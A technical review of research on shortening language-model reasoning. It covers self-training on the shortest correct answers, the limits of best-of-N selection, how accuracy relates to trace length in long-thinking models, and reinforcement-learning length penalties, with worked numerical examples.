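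In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) attribute this kind of difference to familiarity. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model already gives a text high probability, and found that solutions written by language models had much lower perplexity than human ones. When they trained Mistral-7B, a small chat model, on 1,000 examples at a time, it reached 43.4% accuracy on GSM8K with human solutions and 59.7% with GPT-4's. Extra detail doesn't explain the gap, since on algebra problems from MATH, GPT-4's ordinary solutions led to 30.2% accuracy, while a longer step-by-step version led to only 23.9%. Training on the less familiar human algebra solutions also lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 41.3% to 26.4%.

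Familiarity explains the results of training on human solutions well, but it explains the results with GPT-4o's solutions less well. On GSM8K, training on GPT-4o's solutions gave nearly the same accuracy and length as the full self-training method. On MATH, it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy by over 20 points, but Qwen2.5-3B lost almost nothing and Gemma-2-2B improved by 2 points. A plausible reason is that a model with extensive mathematical training has more to lose from copying another model's approach. Self-training was the safer choice on MATH, the harder benchmark.

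### Rational Metareasoning

The closest earlier method comes from De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. They borrowed an idea from cognitive science, that a reasoner should keep thinking only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they score a reasoning trace $z$ of $l(z)$ tokens as

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

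The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the probability of the correct answer. The last term penalizes length, with $\gamma = 0.1$. The method samples four traces per question, keeps those with above-average scores, fine-tunes on them and repeats with the updated model.

When Munkhbat and colleagues reproduced this with four rounds of four samples, they got an average reduction of 12%, about the same as a single round of best-of-16. They suggest that the utility part of the score may not be effective. In their setting, this might be because utility differs little among traces that reliably lead to the right answer. The term $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the same for every trace of a question, so it can't affect the ranking. If one trace raises the probability of the correct answer to 99% and another to 90%, their logarithms differ by 0.095, which offsets about one token of length.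 The score therefore ranks such traces almost entirely by length, as best-of-N does.

De Sabbata and colleagues reported larger savings, but against different baselines. They started from pretrained models without chat training. After fine-tuning, the models wrote traces 35% to 42% shorter than the same models did with worked examples in the prompt, and 23% to 32% shorter than after STaR, an earlier method that trains on correct traces regardless of length. Their data also mixed mathematics with science, commonsense and logic questions. On a broader exam, they found the smallest savings over STaR in subjects that need several steps of reasoning, such as physics and engineering. The lower figure on GSM8K and MATH therefore probably reflects harder material and models that had already had more training, rather than a failed replication.

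### Why more sampling yields so little

Drawing more than 16 answers per question should turn up shorter ones, but the returns diminish quickly. Munkhbat and colleagues tested this on 64 training questions with up to 256 samples each. The length of the shortest correct answer fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each equal reduction in length required multiplying the number of samples. A single answer sampled with the human-written examples in the prompt was on average shorter than the shortest correct answer among 256 sampled without them.

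A simple model shows why. Suppose the lengths of a model's correct answers to a question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean. The expected length of the shortest of N answers, as a share of the mean, is

$$1 - 0.15\, e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Samples | $e_N$ | Expected shortest answer |
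|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 85% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 74% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 65% |
| 256 | 2.83 | 58% |

If every answer is correct, the expected length of the shortest is 74% of the mean with 16 samples and 58% with 256. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, going from 16 samples to 256 would increase sampling time from one hour to about 16. Wrong answers reduce the gain because they use up samples. If a model is right half the time, 16 samples yield about eight correct answers, and the expected shortest is 79% of the mean.

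The 15% is an assumption, and the real spread varies widely between models and tasks. *CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from 13 models on chat and programming tasks, and found average standard deviations from 7% to 45% of the mean. At 7%, the shortest of 16 answers would be 88% of the mean length. At 45%, the formula gives a negative length for the shortest of 256, so the normal distribution is only an illustration. Real answer lengths skew to the right, so the shortest answers may be even harder to find than the table suggests.

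A fine-tuned model also doesn't become as brief as its training data. With the full method, the selected answers averaged about 52% of the baseline length, but the trained models' test answers averaged 70%. Munkhbat and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong answers, which are longer on average and are counted only in the test average. Across methods, shorter training data fairly consistently led to shorter test answers.

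### How far selection can move a model

The amount of change that best-of-N sampling can cause also has a mathematical limit. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question $x$, let $\pi(o \mid x)$ be the default probability of an answer $o$ and $\pi_N(o \mid x)$ its probability after selection. The divergence is the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi_N(o \mid x)}{\pi(o \mid x)}$$

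over answers drawn from $\pi_N$. It is zero if selection changes nothing.

To calculate it, rank every possible answer by length and let $u$ be the share of the default distribution that is shorter than a given answer. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the shortest of N samples, its density is $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, which puts most of the weight near zero. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

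$$\int_0^1 N(1-u)^{N-1} \log\!\left[N(1-u)^{N-1}\right] du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although researchers had often treated it as exact. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selecting the better output can at most double that output's probability, however many samples the model draws, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the same text rarely appears twice among the N samples, as is usually the case with long answers.

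The bound on the divergence is 1.84 for 16 samples and 4.55 for 256. At 1.84, selection makes a typical chosen answer about six times as likely as before. No answer can become more than 16 times as likely, since it has to appear among the 16 samples to be chosen. A solution that the model writes once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in 62,500. Best-of-16 can therefore make a short style typical only if it wasn't very rare to begin with.

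*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an upper bound on the gain possible at a given divergence. If lengths have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, any change in the model with divergence $D$ can reduce the average length by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$. With $\sigma$ at 15% of the mean, a divergence of 1.84 allows a cut of at most 29%, close to the 26% that the best of 16 achieves in the example. A cut of 48%, as in the few-shot training data, would require a divergence of at least 5.1. Few-shot conditioning can achieve this cut because it samples from a different distribution instead of filtering the default one.

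The bound doesn't fully cover self-training. Dropping questions without a correct answer adds to the divergence, though only slightly where the model is usually right. More importantly, the bound applies to the selected answers and not to the fine-tuned model, which may respond to new questions in ways selection didn't determine.

### Does a small shift protect other abilities?

Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept its other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer some support for this in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted well how much performance the model lost on unrelated benchmarks. In their language-model experiments, this divergence explained about 71% of the variation.

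However, they measured the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's answers. Divergence in that direction is large when training makes formerly common answers rare, as training on only the shortest answers does to long ones. Mroueh gives the corresponding bound for best-of-N as $N - 1 - \log N$, or about 12 for 16 samples and 249 for 256. So the 1.84 figure doesn't apply to the measure that predicted forgetting. The relationship may also be weaker than it looked, since *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks.

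A large change in answer length may be a useful warning sign of side effects from fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (2026) compared 60 models after fine-tuning on factual material and found that failures were least frequent when answers stayed within 25% of their original length, and more common when answers became much shorter or longer. The 12% cut from ordinary best-of-16 is well inside that range, but the 36% cut from the full method on GSM8K is outside it. *InstructReplay* covered different models and a different kind of training, so its findings are a reason to test for side effects, not evidence that they occurred. Munkhbat and colleagues tested each model only on the kind of problem it had trained on.

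### Easy and hard questions

The researchers select the shortest correct answer to each question separately. This preserved accuracy better than pooling all correct answers and keeping the shortest overall, which favors easy questions and leaves the model few examples of problems that need longer solutions. In a comparison using only few-shot samples, pooling reduced length to 64.3% of the baseline, against 70.5% with per-question selection, but average relative accuracy was 96.0% rather than 99.0%. Gemma-2-2B had the largest drop, from 90.5% with per-question selection to 75.8% with pooling.

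After models were fine-tuned on their own shortest correct answer to each question, their answers became 20% to 40% shorter on the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, and the reduction shrank as difficulty increased. Munkhbat and colleagues interpret this as the models learning to match their effort to the problem.

A simpler possibility is that the model drops the same amount of introduction and restatement from every answer, without judging difficulty. Cutting 60 tokens would save 30% on a 200-token answer and 10% on a 600-token one. The ice cream answer looks like this kind of saving. Reporting the number of tokens saved at each level, as well as the percentage, would help separate the two explanations.

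De Sabbata and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that models adapt the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. They classed questions as easy if the pretrained model could answer them correctly without writing any reasoning, and as hard otherwise. The chat version of Llama-3.2-3B wrote 221 tokens on the easy questions and 222 on the hard ones. After their training, the pretrained version wrote 72 and 145. A fixed saving could not create a gap that wide from nearly equal lengths. But part of the gap existed before training, since the pretrained model wrote 170 and 210 tokens when prompted with examples.

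### Limits of the evidence

Munkhbat and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks. Among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the reduction in answer length grew with model size, while accuracy showed no clear trend. Three sizes from one developer are too few to predict what would happen in much larger models. The researchers also trained separately for each benchmark, so the results don't show that one round of training could make a model concise in general. They see the light training as consistent with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes the style in which a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

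Other groups have used the same basic method. *Concise-9B* (2026) mentions that the developers of the Kimi models fine-tuned on the shortest correct response out of eight. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-8B, using about 13,000 mathematics problems and eight samples for each. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 8,295 tokens per response across seven benchmarks, which covered science, programming and long documents as well as mathematics. Training reduced this by 9%, to 7,536 tokens, and accuracy went from 69.9% to 69.7%. The reduction is close to what ordinary best-of-16 achieved in the small chat models, even though Qwen3-8B's traces were many times longer.

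## Shorter and longer samples from long-thinking models

Training Qwen3-8B on its shortest correct answers out of eight made its long traces only 9% shorter, even though researchers who sampled long-thinking models repeatedly on the same questions found plenty of much shorter correct traces. The shorter traces were also right more often than the longest ones. Some traces are short only because the first approach happened to work, so it is harder to tell whether a model could write the short version every time.

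### Accuracy by length rank

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues sampled ten answers per question for about 7,500 GSM8K and 7,500 MATH questions, and ranked each question's answers from shortest to longest. They then calculated accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes one answer to every question, which controls for question difficulty.

They tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters. R1-Distill-1.5B is a distilled model, meaning it learned to write long traces by imitating those of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepScaleR-1.5B is the same model after further reinforcement learning.

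| Model | Questions | Most accurate rank | Shortest answer correct | Tokens, correct answers | Tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | 4th shortest | over 60% | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH | 2nd shortest | over 70% | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | 2nd shortest | over 80% | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH | shortest | over 80% | 2,460 | 6,106 |

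The shortest answer was correct for over 60% of questions in every setting, but many of those questions were easy. DeepScaleR answered 71% of the MATH questions correctly on all ten attempts, so its shortest answer to each of those had to be correct. For questions with both right and wrong answers, the published figures imply that the shortest was correct at least 45% to 56% of the time, depending on the setting.

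In three of the four settings, the shortest answer was not the most accurate, which fits what He and colleagues found for partly solvable questions. Some of the shortest answers presumably skip necessary work.

The token limit of about 8,000 complicates the MATH results, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong and ranks among the longest. Wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000 tokens, so many of them were probably cut off. If every wrong answer either hit the limit or was as long as the average correct one, about two thirds of them would have hit it. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-1.5B's wrong answers averaged only about a tenth of the limit, so at most about a tenth of them can have reached it. The limit therefore affects this comparison the least of the four, and this is also the one where accuracy peaked furthest from the shortest answer.

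### The shortest of twenty traces

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on harder questions. They used 30 problems from each of three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT) and the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond. They sampled 20 traces per question at temperature 0.7, with a budget of 32,768 tokens. For this comparison they left out traces that didn't finish within the budget. The table gives averages over the three competitions.

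| Model | Random trace | Shortest trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-Distill-32B | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

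The shortest traces were roughly 25% to 50% shorter than random ones, and choosing them raised accuracy in mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points. So long-thinking models do sometimes produce traces well below their typical length. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the shortest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the reductions in the table imply a standard deviation of about 17% to 26% of the mean.

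These figures include wrong answers, but correct traces seem to vary in length about as much. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the shortest of three correct DeepSeek-R1 traces on MATH-500 was 16.3% shorter than a random one, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19%.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, also found that the shortest response beat the longest for most models, by 7 to 11 points on one dataset. It interprets this as a sign that concise reasoning often takes the most direct route to the solution. But the gap could equally arise because the longest responses are unusually bad, and the results from Hassid and colleagues mostly support this explanation. The longest trace did worse than a random one for all four models on all four benchmarks. The shortest did better than a random one in 12 of the 16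 cases. It did worse in the other four, sometimes only slightly, but choosing QwQ-32B's shortest trace on AIME 2025 lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 66.7%. Averaged over the three mathematics competitions, choosing the longest trace lowered accuracy by roughly four to six times as many points as choosing the shortest raised it, for every model except Nemotron.

Some of the gains are also small given how few questions the benchmarks have. QwQ-32B's gain of 2.2 points is two problems out of 90. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that scores on such small benchmarks could have standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when an evaluation was repeated with different random seeds.

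### Stopping when the first traces finish

Hassid and colleagues turned their result into a sampling rule called short-m@k. The model starts k traces in parallel, and the system stops all of them as soon as m have finished thinking. The final answer is the most common one among those m, with ties going to the shortest trace.

Suppose five traces would take 4,000, 5,000, 6,500, 11,000 and 18,000 tokens. An ordinary majority vote requires all five to finish, which takes 44,500 tokens. With m = 3, the system stops generating when the third trace finishes at 6,500 tokens. The two unfinished traces have also used 6,500 tokens each by then, so the total is 28,500 tokens, 36% less. The wait for an answer falls by almost two thirds.

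With m = 3, the rule beat majority voting at every compute budget in mathematics and was up to 33% faster. Taking only the first trace to finish worked well with few samples, but majority voting overtook it in three of the four models as k grew. *OpenThoughts* likewise found that a majority vote was often better than the shortest response. The shortest trace tends to get shorter as more are sampled, and a vote among three guards against one that ended too early.

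### Hard questions and unfinished traces

Comparisons that pool different questions don't control for difficulty, which can have a large effect on length. Hassid and colleagues sorted questions into thirds by how often each model solved them, and the models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on the hardest third as on the easiest. In mathematics, correct traces were still shorter than wrong ones within each third where the models made mistakes. But on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, correct traces were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since the questions are multiple-choice.

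Zhai and colleagues pooled questions when they compared accuracy at different lengths. They sampled three answers to each of 150 MATH-500 problems from four models, then divided each model's 450 answers into tenths by length:

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth | Mean words in longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
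| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

They conclude that longer traces are more likely to fail in DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled version, but that the relation is essentially flat in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They take an unusually long trace from the first two models to mean that the model is having difficulty with the problem, and they think Qwen3 writes long traces by default. Qwen3's curve is not very flat, since it falls from 100% to 68.9% before recovering, but each tenth contains only 45 answers, so differences of ten points could be chance.

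The contrast may also come from the token budget. Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the longest tenth of Qwen3's answers averaged 8,898 words, which can't fit into that many tokens. The limit therefore seems not to have applied to Qwen3, and probably not to QwQ either. The longest tenths from the other two models averaged about 4,500 to 4,700 words, or roughly 8,192 tokens if mathematical text takes 1.8 tokens per word. If the limit did apply to those two models, many of their longest answers were unfinished, and the apparent difference between the models would come partly from how the researchers ran them.

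In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. On the 2024 problems, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one 14,898. They also discarded traces above various lengths and recalculated accuracy. A limit of 10,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 82.9%, but limits of 5,000 and 2,000 lowered it to 45.7% and 10.0%.

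This collapse may reflect missing traces rather than wrong answers. At 2,000 words, accuracy was 10.0% for 2024 and 6.7% for 2025, exactly three and two problems out of 30, so the calculation probably scored a problem as zero if it had no trace that short. Only about 12 of the 6,000 traces were under 2,000 words, so at least three quarters of the problems had none in 100 attempts. This suggests that there is a limit to how short traces get on hard problems.

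### Lucky starts

When two traces answer the same question and both finish, one may still be longer because the model got stuck. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. Correct mathematics traces from R1-Distill-32B contained an average of 95 such words, while wrong ones contained 352. Wrong traces are longer, but in most cases they also contained more of these words than correct traces of similar length.

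Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, score each line of its traces for how strongly it revised earlier work. In the last twentieth of the AIME 2024 traces, 4% to 5% of lines in correct traces contained at least a moderate revision, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Revision wasn't a bad sign in itself, since the first such revision typically came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000, but in wrong traces the revisions continued until the end.

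This matters because a model can produce short correct traces without being able to shorten its reasoning at will. Imagine a model that solves a problem by trying one approach after another. Each approach takes 3,000 tokens and works 30% of the time. The model stops as soon as one works, and after six failures it gives a wrong answer. Then:

| Choice of trace | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trace | about 8,800 on average | 88% |
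| Shortest of 20 | almost always 3,000 | almost 100% |
| Longest of 20 | almost always 18,000 | about 32% |
| One trace with a budget of 3,000 tokens | 3,000 | 30% |

The shortest traces in this model are much more accurate than the longest, as in the real data, even though the model wastes no tokens. A trace is short when the first approach works, and the model can't predict which approach will work. Running 20 traces and stopping at the first to finish gives a fast and accurate answer, but uses 60,000 tokens in total, almost seven times as many as one ordinary trace. The success of short-m@k is therefore weak evidence that a model could reason more concisely in a single attempt.

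### Text written after the answer

Traces that continue after the model could already have answered are better evidence of waste. To measure this, Zhai and colleagues cut each correct trace after its first step, its first two steps, and so on. After each cut they inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking and had it answer immediately, in at most 64 tokens. If a trace has $N$ steps and the model first gives the correct answer after $k^\star$ of them, its redundancy is

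$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^\star}{N}$$

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% for the four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the correct traces. One trace took 86 steps to find the domain of log x², although the first step had settled it. The other 85 steps were alternative derivations of the same result and speculation about whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. A base-conversion problem, by contrast, needed all 45 of its steps. Redundancy fell as problems got harder. For R1-Distill-7B, it fell from 73% on the easiest MATH level to 46% on the hardest.

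These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning the models could leave out. The test starts after one step, so it doesn't show how often a model would have been right with no trace. When GPT-4o-mini read the shortened traces, with instructions to answer only from the reasoning provided, the redundancy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's MATH-500 traces was 31%, compared with 91% when Qwen3 answered. So the early steps often didn't contain enough for another model to find the solution, and Qwen3 must have worked out the rest internally, guessed, or recalled the answer.

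The measure also stops at the first correct answer, even if the model would have switched to a different answer a few steps later. A stricter measure is slack, the part of a trace written after the model's answer has settled, meaning that stopping the model there or at any later point would yield the same final answer.

That point is hard to recognize while the model is still generating the trace. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before the final calculation.

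They also offer a proof that rewarding only correct answers makes overthinking inevitable, but it doesn't establish this for every model trained that way. They assume that a problem needs $K$ successful steps and that each attempted step succeeds with probability $p$. They argue that no policy with a finite average length can be optimal, since more attempts can only help. But a policy that stops once it has $K$ successes is always right and takes $K/p$ steps on average, which is finite. The theorem would hold for a model that can't tell whether its steps have succeeded, which may be the case on some hard problems.

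### Whether models know when to stop

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for the step where the correct answer first appeared in MATH-500 traces. More than half of the sampled traces continued well past that step. In one example, the model reached the answer in 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping.

They suspected that sampling one token at a time misses good places to stop, so they replaced it with a search that follows several partial traces at once. With width $m$, the search extends each of $m$ partial traces with its $2m$ most likely next tokens. It then keeps the $m$ traces with the highest average log-probability per token:

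$$\Phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A trace can end when the end-of-thinking marker is among the likely next tokens. On 100 MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-7B got 84% right with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per answer. A search of width 4 raised accuracy to 92% and used 2,609 tokens. Stopping earlier doesn't explain the improvement, because ranking partial traces by the probability of their latest token alone shortened answers to 2,129 tokens but lowered accuracy to 79%.

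In the traces with high average probability, the closing marker was usually the top-ranked option when it appeared. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the models implicitly know when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their results show more directly that the models give a high average probability to some short, correct traces that ordinary sampling tends to miss. The search can change all of the reasoning, not just the stopping point, so it doesn't separately test whether the models know when to stop.

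The accuracy gain may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Ordinary sampling used temperature 1 and a 10,000-token budget, while in the paper's main results the same model scored 91.6% on all of MATH-500. The 24% reduction in length counts only the finished answer, not the discarded traces.

### Training on the shorter traces

Training can test whether a model can write shorter traces in one attempt. Hassid and colleagues had QwQ-32B write ten traces for each of 1,000 questions, then trained a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question. On the mathematics competitions, training on the shortest traces gave 57.9% accuracy with 16,706 tokens, and training on random ones gave 56.3% with 17,729. That is a saving of only 6%, whereas choosing QwQ's own shortest trace out of 20 had saved 31%, though on different questions. The lucky-start explanation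 would predict a gap like this, because imitating traces where the first approach worked doesn't ensure that it will work on a new problem. The experiment also distilled QwQ's traces into another model, so it doesn't directly test what QwQ could do.

Su and colleagues trained each of their two models on its own output. They sampled two answers per question and, without checking whether either was correct, used a preference-training method called SimPO to make the shorter one more likely. Average length fell by about 30% to 60%, and accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct answers also became 10% to 25% shorter.

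Huang and colleagues got larger reductions by using their search during reinforcement learning. For each question, a faster version of the search that extends traces by whole steps supplied two of the eight answers, and ordinary sampling supplied the other six. Qwen3-8B's results before and after training were:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
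|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| With two search answers in eight | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

Traces became about 45% shorter on both benchmarks with almost no change in accuracy, and the trained model no longer needed the search to produce the shorter traces. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced roughly half of this reduction. After training with the search, far fewer correct traces continued past the first appearance of the answer, so at least part of the reduction came from dropping text after the model had already found a solution.

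## Reinforcement learning that favours short correct answers

Huang and colleagues shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by mixing answers from a search into its reinforcement learning. Ordinary samples can serve the same purpose, because this kind of training already produces a group of answers of different lengths to each question. Developers can either add a length penalty to the reward, so that longer answers score lower, or leave the reward unchanged and give extra reinforcement to the shortest correct answer in each group. Penalties tend to shorten answers more, but they also reduce accuracy more.

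### Penalties in the reward

An early length penalty comes from Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, who saw their model's answers grow during reinforcement learning. For an answer of $L$ tokens, in a group whose shortest and longest answers have $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ tokens, they calculated

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

A correct answer gets $\lambda$ added to its usual reward, so the shortest answer in the group can gain 0.5 and the longest can lose 0.5. A wrong answer gets $\lambda$ only when $\lambda$ is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The developers trained without this term at first and added it later.

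They also trained versions of the model to produce shorter reasoning. They fine-tuned one on the shortest correct answer out of eight, the selection rule that Munkhbat and colleagues used. They gave another a further round of reinforcement learning aimed at shorter answers, and it scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens.

Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, built the shortest correct answer into the reward itself. Its length becomes the target $L^*$ for the group, and each answer scores

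$$r = \alpha c - \beta\,|L - L^*|$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 and $\alpha$ to 1 or 2. With $\alpha = 2$, being correct is worth as much as 2,000 tokens. If no answer in the group is correct, the target is the group's average length.

The method made a distilled 7B model's answers about 62% shorter, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Accuracy on AIME rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, but this is only five more problems solved out of 30, with one attempt at each. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.9% for the 7B model and from 72.0% to 62.8% for the 1.5B version.

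### Reinforcing the shortest correct answer

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, keep length out of the reward. Their method, ICR for short, runs ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness and adds a second term that applies only to the shortest correct answer in each group:

$$J_{\text{ICR}} = J_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t},\, \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 0.8, 1.2)\big)\right]$$

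Here $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary objective, $G$ is the group size (eight in the experiments) and $S$ contains the shortest correct answer, or answers if tied. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled the answer. Training raises this ratio for every token of a selected answer, and the clipping removes the incentive once the token is 20% more likely than it was at sampling. The extra term has no effect if every answer in the group is wrong.

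To compare the methods, suppose a group has four answers of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and those with 2,000 and 6,000 are correct. The table shows how strongly each method reinforces (positive) or discourages (negative) each answer, using the group normalization described for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The values are calculated with a weight of 1 for the Kimi penalty, $\alpha = 2$ for ShorterBetter and $\alpha = 0.5$ for ICR.

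| Answer | Correctness only | Kimi penalty | ShorterBetter | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens, correct | +1.00 | +1.36 | +1.41 | +1.50 |
| 4,000 tokens, wrong | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 6,000 tokens, correct | +1.00 | +0.49 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 8,000 tokens, wrong | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.41 | −1.00 |

Under ShorterBetter, the long correct answer is reinforced no more than the shorter wrong one. The Kimi penalty halves the reinforcement of the long correct answer and penalises the 4,000-token mistake less. ICR changes only the top row, so a long correct answer to a hard question keeps its full reinforcement.

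Wang and colleagues describe the selected answers as samples from a "virtual shorter distribution". It is virtual because it comes from keeping only the shortest correct answer in each group of the model's own outputs, not from a separate model. In their training runs, the selected answers were always shorter than those of a model trained for correctness alone, and the ICR model's average answer length stayed between the two.

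This is best-of-8 selection again, but the model draws new samples after each update, so the short answers from one stage can become typical in the next. In the earlier example with a 15% spread, the shortest of eight correct answers averaged 79% of the mean length. If the mean fell to 79% of its previous value in each of three successive stages, and the relative spread stayed the same, the model's answers would end up about half their original length.

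One of Wang and colleagues' control experiments comes close to testing this. They trained Qwen3-4B with the extra term alone, so the model only imitated its own shortest correct answers and had no other signal about correctness. Its answers across seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 8,809 tokens to 4,815, and accuracy stayed at 68.4%. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the full method reached 71.3% at a similar length. But it is one of the more favorable results so far for the hypothesis of latent concise reasoning, since a single round of the same selection had shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by only 9%. The two experiments used different models and benchmarks, though, and the token budgets also complicate the comparison.

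### Overthinking as a correlation

ICR relies on a definition of overthinking based on the correlation between answer length and correctness. Wang and colleagues calculate this correlation within each group, then average it over the groups in a training batch. They call a negative average overthinking, because shorter answers are then more likely to be correct, and a positive average underthinking.

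In the group of four, the correct answers average 4,000 tokens and the whole group averages 5,000. The correlation is −0.45, so this group counts as overthinking. In any single group, the gap between the two averages is

$$\bar{L}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{L} = r\,\sigma_L\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $\sigma_L$ the standard deviation of the lengths and $p$ the share of correct answers. For the example, this is −0.447 × 2,236 × 1, or −1,000 tokens. A negative correlation therefore does mean that correct answers are shorter than average within that group, and the shortest correct answer must be shorter still or equal to their average.

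Wang and colleagues extend this to averages over many groups. They argue that if the average correlation is negative, the shortest correct answers are on average shorter than their groups' mean lengths. This doesn't follow, because a correlation has no units, while the gap in tokens also depends on $\sigma_L$ and $p$. Two groups are enough for a counterexample:

| Group | Lengths | Correct | Correlation | Shortest correct, relative to group mean |
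|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 200, 400, 600, 800 | 200 and 400 | −0.89 | −300 |
| Hard question | 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 | 6,000 | +0.26 | +1,000 |
| Average | | | −0.32 | +350 |

The average correlation is clearly negative, yet the shortest correct answers are on average 350 tokens longer than their group means. Dividing each length by its group's mean would remove the difference in scale but not the difference in $p$. So the claim needs an additional assumption, such as a negative correlation in every group.

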